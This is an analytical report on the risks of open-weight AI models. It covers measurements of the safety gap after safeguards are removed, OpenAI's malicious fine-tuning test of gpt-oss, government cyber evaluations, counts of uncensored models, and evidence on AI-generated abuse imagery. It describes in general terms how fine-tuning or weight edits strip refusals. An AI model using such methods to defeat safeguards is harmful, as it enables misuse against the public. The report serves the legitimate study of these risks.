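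This is why the 2026 Report calls for tests that account for people removing the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate helps predict what ordinary users will see, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get.

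### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a simple way to measure the difference. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and they estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as a product:

effective dangerous capability = share of harmful requests it complies with × accuracy on a test of related knowledge

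The safety gap is this figure without safeguards minus the figure with them. For biology, the researchers used 283 questions about biological weapons to measure compliance and WMDP to measure accuracy. WMDP's questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep any remaining refusals from affecting the accuracy score, the researchers used the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, regardless of what it would have written.

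The tests covered five Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, or changing the weights by a method that needs no training, raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed when the safeguards were removed, staying at about 55% for the smallest Llama model and about 85% for the largest.

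Suppose the smallest and largest Llama both comply with 5% of harmful requests before tampering and 95% after it. They would look about equally safe before tampering, with scores of 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03 and 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04, but would score 0.52 and 0.81 afterward. The real results followed roughly this pattern in both families, although Llama-3.3-70B complied unusually often before tampering.

The absolute numbers deserve little weight. A model that guessed every WMDP answer and complied with every request would score about 0.25. The product may also overstate the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues accept, because a model that picks the right answer to a harmless question may not be able to give correct instructions for a harmful one. The finding that the gap widens with size is more reliable, because larger models know more by any measure. But it comes from two model families with ordinary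 safety training, and the gap might be smaller in a model trained on filtered data.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The method that required no training caused almost no loss, so an attacker may not have to accept a worse model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

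Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but a well-funded attacker could also train it to be better at a harmful task. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried both, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning, on gpt-oss-120b before the company released it in August 2025.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who still could not build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning system, which it uses for its reasoning models. They trained one copy to comply with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability. A second copy also trained on biology with a web browser, and a third trained on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in security competitions.

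The researchers tested whether any copy would reach "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed its closed model o3 below High, but less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release it had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The researchers mainly compared the copies with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions.

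| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a threat | 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

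(OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first on the second test as well. The card used the final version of the model and the paper a slightly earlier one.)

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest other open-weight model when SecureBio did its analysis. Two more open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while the work was under way. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, but on the unpublished procedures, both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models.

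In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The fine-tuned copy scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures were mostly general errors, such as poor time management or giving up too soon on an approach that was working.

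OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this fine-tuning.

### How much weight the gpt-oss test can bear

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's training system, which few attackers could match, but they did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore understates what attackers could do with the rival models and makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it probably was. This makes the finding that gpt-oss added little to existing open models fairly cautious.

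The claim about the High threshold is harder to check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It counts five of the urgent ones as implemented. For example, OpenAI corrected a test on laboratory procedures that had overestimated performance, and it added training data closer to that test. METR counts the sixth, to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

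Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High. That matters because, by METR's account, o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published procedures. It is unclear what that test's 54% baseline represents, because the model card calls it the experts' consensus score and the paper calls it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

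METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI also restricted the reviewers to proposals it could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The study also includes a small test of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before pretraining gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues based their judgement that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss on this result. But it is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving a dataset leaves a great deal to learn from, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything they could find.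 OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material, but the comparison does not isolate that filter's effect.

On balance, the test is good evidence that gpt-oss added little to the biological abilities of open models in August 2025, but weaker evidence that the model was safely below a threshold that OpenAI has not published. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

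### What other developers report

The gpt-oss test stands out mainly because other developers reported nothing like it. Casper and colleagues used download figures from October 2025 to find the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released language models that year, then read the documentation for each one's most popular model or family.

| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tests after tampering |
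|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
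| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance, releasing the model in stages, or methods for tracing copies. The column on training data is less encouraging than it looks, because some entries describe data for later safety training rather than the filtering of pretraining data. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only two of the reports on these generators mentioned choosing data for safety, and none mentioned tests after tampering.

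A developer may do more than it reports, as the survey acknowledges. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Outsiders can't learn much from such an assessment. The survey is also more than a year old, and several of these developers have since released newer models.

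### How far open models trail closed ones

Government institutes have tested some of the newer models themselves, mostly to find out how long open models take to match what closed models could already do. The delay gives people who defend computer networks time to prepare.

The 2026 Report put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at less than a year, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. The most detailed recent figures are for cybersecurity. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and found a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

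AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second, called The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even then. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on this test, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better.

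The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the short tasks, but not consistently enough to stop AISI from testing it.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot AI had put the model online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the public had an independent assessment before the weights were due. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

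The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

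These results make it hard to state the open models' lag as one number. Kimi K3 completed the whole of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April 2026. The open models were therefore about three months behind in first completing it, but further behind in reliability, because the two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

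Two newer estimates use other measures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general benchmark scores on 3 December and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

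| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
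| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General benchmarks | About 6 months |

All the recent estimates are consistent with the 2026 Report's figure of "less than a year", and most are well under a year. It is less clear whether the gap is still narrowing. Barry's figure is close to the upper end of AISI's range, but the two come from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

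A lag measured in months can also hide a growing gap in ability, since an open model can stay six months behind while closed models improve quickly. AISI's December results suggest that the leading closed models have improved a lot. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. If open models kept to their recent lag, one would be able to do the same some time in 2027. However, AISI cautioned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

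### Why a low score is only a lower bound

Testers can try only some of the ways to get a dangerous performance out of a model, so:

best score found in testing ≤ best score anyone could get

The gap between the two sides depends partly on how hard the testers tried to get the models' best performance. AISI made no special effort to do this with the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. OpenAI tried much harder, but Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have raised the scores further. Their training dataset was fairly small and had gaps. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which one model plans an attack and hands parts of it to others. They also did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

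Repeated attempts could also help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their existing scores that the fine-tuned model would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would probably set off an alarm first.

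Better tools may matter most when a model has the skill for a task but loses track of its plan. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled on The Last Ones because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, a program that tracks progress and restates the plan might get them further without any change to the weights.

The inequality applies to test scores, and a high score can still overstate the real danger. The Last Ones has a route to the target built in deliberately, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Most of OpenAI's biology tests are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and spotting a mistake in a written procedure does not show that a model could guide a beginner through the laboratory work. These problems could offset the ones that make scores too low, but nobody knows by how much.

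The best achievable score can also rise after release, because the weights stay available while other people's methods improve. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples and longer reasoning have taken models well beyond their advertised abilities. People who add skills to a model may mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's test did not cover that case, because its imagined attacker started from the model OpenAI released.

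## What has happened to models after release

In 2024, Microsoft released a language model that had missed its required toxicity testing, then deleted it within hours. But several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Few developers will ever act faster, so the case is good evidence for the 2026 Report's premise that nobody can recall released weights.

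### What a hosting platform can remove

The 2026 Report cites an older case, GPT-4chan. A machine learning researcher released this model in June 2022 after training it largely on hate speech, memes and other posts from the message board 4chan (Vee, 2022, *Automated Trolling*). Hugging Face, which hosted the model, at first left it up. The company explained on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, that the page carried clear warnings and that it had switched off the feature for trying the model online. According to The Gradient, Hugging Face then limited who could download the model and soon afterwards disabled access for everyone. By then more than 1,000 users had downloaded it, AI Business reported in *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*.

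Hugging Face could take these steps only on its own page. It couldn't reach the copies on those users' computers or any they had passed on. Bengio and colleagues still consider removal a "significant barrier" to many casual malicious users. That is plausible, because a casual user probably won't search for long, but GPT-4chan is the only case they cite, and it doesn't show how many people Hugging Face stopped.

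Removal can also prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, another hosting site announced, under pressure from payment processors, that it would ban models made to recreate the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before taking the models down, and users organised to archive them. More than 5,000 of the banned models ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice is fair to uploaders who would otherwise lose their work, but here it also gave other people time to copy the models.

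When a company changes a closed model on its servers, the change reaches every user, as when OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. No government could force the withdrawal of a model that people already have on their own computers.

Users of an open model have to install any fix themselves. Bengio and colleagues add that when companies build an open model into their products, those products inherit its flaws, so some people will use a faulty model without knowing it.

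### Counting altered language models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, made one of the largest counts of "uncensored" language models, meaning models without proper safeguards. They began with 1,218 known examples and trained a program to find others from records of how the models on Hugging Face were made from one another. The program identified 11,598. The researchers tested 84 of these models and 22 ordinary ones on 55 harmful requests each. The uncensored models answered without refusing 69% of the time, and the ordinary ones did so 23% of the time.

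The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the ten most downloaded had about 85 million, or 47% of the total. Most of those ten are ordinary releases that nobody had altered. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The model count is therefore a reasonable guide to how many available models will answer harmful requests, but a poor guide to how many people use models with their safeguards removed.

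10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only models that someone had deliberately altered to remove safeguards. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people published 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 copies compressed to run on ordinary computers. The researchers found candidates by keyword and had an AI model sort them. They did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown, and they give no download figures.

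Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable image model variants made to depict identifiable people, 96% of them targeting women. Most were on one site, although they broke its terms of service.

| Study | What it counted | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Language models without proper safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | Program trained on known examples, with a sample tested |
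| 10a Labs | Language models altered to remove safeguards | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Keyword search, then an AI classifier |
| *Deepfakes on Demand* | Image models altered to depict identifiable people | Almost 35,000 | Analysis of the models' published descriptions |

These figures can't be added together, since the first two overlap. Both also include many duplicates, so the number of distinct altered models is far lower than either total. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of others, as were about two thirds of the entries in the 10a Labs data.

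According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new altered models a month until late 2025. The rate rose to about 338 a month after someone released software that automates the alterations.

### How copies outlast the original

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each altered model, mostly made by people other than those who had altered it. Removing the original page therefore often leaves other copies online.

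The number of copies per model varies widely. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and some models may have no copies. A popular altered model is probably very hard to remove from the internet. An obscure one might disappear from the internet when its page is removed, but people who had downloaded it would still have it.

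Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so the researchers argue that acting against a few large republishers would affect supply more than acting against the many people who alter models. This seems right in the short term, but others could take over the work. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The researchers say its models persist elsewhere as further copies but do not say how many. Counting copies before and after the removal would have been a good test of their argument.

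Models also spread between hosting platforms. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the models they had found on Hugging Face, and found a third of them on at least one. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences, and its moderators relied on users to report problems. Hugging Face could remove more models than it does, but searching its own site would not find the copies elsewhere.

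### Image models and child sexual abuse material

The best-documented harm from altered open models is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that modified open-weight image models had become "the most common tools" for making it. One of the three works they cite, *Deepfakes on Demand*, shows how many altered image models are available, but most of its evidence concerns women, and it does not measure which tools people use to make abuse images of children.

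More direct evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the internet. For the 2024 report *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?*, IWF analysts collected the AI-generated images that users had posted to one dark-web forum over 30 days. They assessed 12,148 images and judged 3,512 criminal under UK law. They then searched the image files for information about how the images were made.

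| Images | Number | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 12,148 | 100% |
| With useful information in the file | 1,675 | 14% |
| With details of the main model used | 1,290 | 11% |
| Made with a main model that anyone could download | At least 897 | At least 7% |

At least 70% of the images with details of the main model came from a publicly downloadable model, though not necessarily a modified one. The other 30% may have come from models that people had fine-tuned on abuse material. But the researchers could identify the model for only about one image in nine, all from a single forum, and they warn that many of these probably came from the same few people.

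The claim in the Key Update is probably still correct. The IWF had monitored this material since early 2023 and based its conclusion that open models were the main threat on more than this one count. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a scholarly review, likewise calls the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 a step-change, because people without technical skill could use them. The evidence that open models were still the most common tools by November 2025 is weaker, because the forum study was then more than a year old.

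IWF found far more material in 2025. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). These included 3,443 videos, compared with 13 the year before. The number depends partly on where analysts look, but that could hardly explain an increase of this size. IWF does not break these figures down by model, so they show that the harm is growing but not how much of it involves open weights. IWF was more specific about the few videos it had seen by spring 2024, reporting in *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* that free, open-source software "appears to be behind many" of them.

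The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* describes a web page with links to fine-tuned models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The foundation can ask websites to take down an image, but copies often remain. Anyone who keeps a model file can continue to produce new images of the same child.

In February 2025, the UK Government used its Crime and Policing Bill to introduce an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate such images. The ban on possession covers files on people's own computers, which hosting platforms can't remove, although the police still have to find them.

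### A pilot test of help with terrorism

In July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of how language models respond to requests for help with terrorism. It tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to single text requests, with no jailbreaks or second attempts.

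The models refused 57% of requests outright. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all answers gave more help than an ordinary web search would. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim, and with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

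The last result, which bears most directly on open weights, suggests that altered models in circulation refuse very little. But it comes from only two models, and the answers they give may be wrong. The pilot did not find that open models with their safeguards in place were generally worse than closed ones. The two safest were a closed model from Anthropic and an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. However, the pilot included only four closed models, too few to show much about that comparison either way. It also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified.

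Tech Against Terrorism also argues more broadly that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, and that such a model would suit terrorists well because it is cheap and no company can monitor their use or cut them off. The pilot did not test either claim. Tech Against Terrorism does not oppose open release, but it wants developers to try removing their own safeguards first, publish the results, and consider restricting release if a highly capable model fails this test.

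That recommendation seems sensible and is close to the 2026 Report's. But OpenAI had published such a test for gpt-oss, so the organisation goes too far in adding that it knows of no major open-weight release with one. The complaint is fair about most other developers.

### Why few harms can be traced to a model

Apart from abuse images, there are few public cases from 2025 and 2026 of a specific harm being tied to a specific open-weight model. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which someone used AI for practical help. Its totals don't separate open models from closed ones or show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

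Companies that run closed models can see how people use them. Much of what is known about AI in cyberattacks comes from these companies' security analyses, which Bengio and colleagues cite as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools. Nobody has comparable records for models running on private computers, so a simple count of known incidents would make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are.

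Even public websites are hard to trace to the models they use. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored AI text services, and identified the underlying models for 65 of them by checking settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic. Of those 65, 52 used at least one model from the team's list of uncensored models, most often for sexual role-play, and ten of the 52 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also offered ordinary or closed models, so a harmful output from one of these sites did not necessarily come from an uncensored model.

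The same researchers searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored models. Some advertised services for writing malicious code, while others explained how to build such a service. The listings are evidence that criminals are interested in open models, but they do not show that the services worked or that anyone used them to commit a crime.

Published programs built on such models are easier to trace, although researchers disagree about how many are malicious. 10a Labs classed 411 of 1,643 programs on GitHub (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 programs and judged 14 (about 6%) to be designed for malicious services. The two studies examined different programs and used different definitions, but the gap is wide enough that neither percentage should be treated as settled.

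Someone who runs a model at home leaves none of these clues. An investigator may have only a piece of text or an image, and 86% of the images in the forum study carried no useful information about their origin. Even if the investigator identifies the original model, one person may have altered it and another republished it. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should then be held accountable. The small number of traced cases is therefore weak evidence that the harm is small, but it doesn't show that much harm is hidden.

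### Stolen weights

Closed weights would be just as hard to recall if someone stole or leaked them. The 2026 Report says no theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Bengio and colleagues mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Companies could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years.

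The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring. A company might not notice that someone had copied its weights, and a thief who used them privately would be about as hard to detect as anyone else running a model at home.

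## Weighing marginal risk against the benefits of release

Even a full record of the harm people have done with open-weight models would not settle whether releasing those models was a mistake. Offenders might have done some of the harm with other tools, and the same releases helped people who meant no harm. Marginal risk allows for the other tools by comparing two situations:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk if it does not

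Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the baseline, the risk without the release. People who accept this definition can still disagree sharply about a release, because they may compare it with a world that has closed chatbots, earlier open models, or no modern AI at all.

### How the idea reached the safety reports

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. They based their method on threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have a stake in openness.

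In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, used the same approach in a report that President Biden had ordered. NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with public weights than for similar closed models.
2. It is greater for these powerful models than for smaller models or other technologies, such as search engines.
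3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

The third condition makes sense for judging what a new restriction could achieve, since no restriction can recall models that are already out. But it also adds every earlier open model to the baseline. NTIA saw this danger and added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

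Most of the organisations that sent NTIA comments agreed with this way of measuring risk. They included Meta and Microsoft but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which helps explain why the 2025 Report could claim a "high-level consensus" six months later. They did not necessarily agree on what to do about the risk. The software company Databricks, for instance, concluded that developers should be free to release even the most capable models.

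The 2025 Report's definition of marginal risk allowed for a release to "increase or decrease" a risk, so marginal risk can be negative, for example if a model helps network defenders more than it helps attackers. The 2026 Report's baseline of "existing models or other technologies" is closer to NTIA's third condition than the 2025 wording was.

### The six steps of an assessment

Kapoor and colleagues divided an assessment into six steps and worked through two kinds of misuse as examples.

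| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use AI to search for flaws | Individuals or groups alter images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photo editing and face swapping came first; one chat bot made over 100,000 images of women |
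| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms take down known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Anyone can use a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person; several real cases of harm |
| 5. Ease of defence | Defenders can use AI too | Stopping the general models is infeasible; acting against tailored models and the images is not |
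| 6. Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools | Released models will stay in use even if later ones are safer |
| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Nobody can recall or monitor an open model in either case, but the conclusions are opposite because the cases differ in what attackers could do before the model's release and what anyone can do about it now.

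The second step matters a great deal in biology. A language model's accurate description of a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if an encyclopaedia contains the same information. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Those results are now old, and a year later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology. Finding information is also only part of what a chatbot offers.

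Their conclusion on software flaws is also dated. They assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By July 2026 an open model, Kimi K3, could sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Someone would need to redo the assessment, but this result doesn't show that the marginal risk is now high, because defenders also have much better tools. Because the assumptions were written down, it is clear which ones to check.

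Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They said these six might still be right, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the risk.

NTIA pointed out that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, which provides little evidence of how much risk a future model will add. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the release it would have prevented. Even people who agree on every known fact will tend to disagree about a release if some require proof of added harm before restricting a model and others require proof of safety before releasing it.

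### Choosing the baseline

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two baselines that developers often confuse. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

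Suppose again that ten open models are released, each raising some risk by 5% over the one before, and that there were 100 serious incidents a year before the first release. These numbers are invented.

| Release | Incidents a year afterwards | Increase over previous level | Increase over level after first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 5% | – |
| Second | 110 | 5% | 5% |
| Third | 116 | 5% | 10% |
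| Fifth | 128 | 5% | 22% |
| Ninth | 155 | 5% | 48% |
| Tenth | 163 | 5% | 55% |

Now suppose the rule is to reject any model that raises the risk by more than 10% above the baseline. The tenth release passes easily if the baseline is the previous model, as all the others did, but the same release fails if the baseline is the first model, because the risk is then 55% higher. Measured from before any release, the total increase is 63%.

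The moving baseline is right for working out what refusing a release would achieve, and the fixed one is right for deciding whether the overall level of incidents has become unacceptable. Refusing the tenth release would prevent about eight incidents a year, the difference between 163 and 155. The other 55 extra incidents would still happen, because nobody can recall the first nine models. A regulator who considers only what the next refusal would achieve will approve every release. Checking the total helps little if the regulator first does so after nine releases.

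The fixed baseline is therefore useful mainly if someone applies it early. Under the 10% limit, the third model would already have failed because its risk was 10.25% above the first model's, and the total risk would have stayed at about 110. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make the same objection specifically about open weights. They call judging each open release against the last a "slippery slope" and warn of exponential growth in risk. In the example, the total grows exactly exponentially, reaching 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n releases. Real risks won't rise so evenly. Better defences may lower them for a while, or one model may cross a threshold that its predecessors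 had not come near.

How large an increase looks also depends on whether assessors express it as a percentage or an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the same 5% means five more incidents a year for the first release and nearly eight for the tenth.

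### Comparisons with competitors' models

Some companies use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

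The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce external safeguards on it. A capable open release could also give closed developers a reason to relax their own protections, so its full marginal risk might include harm done with other companies' models. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility about Meta, which considers benefits under its framework when deciding how to release a model.

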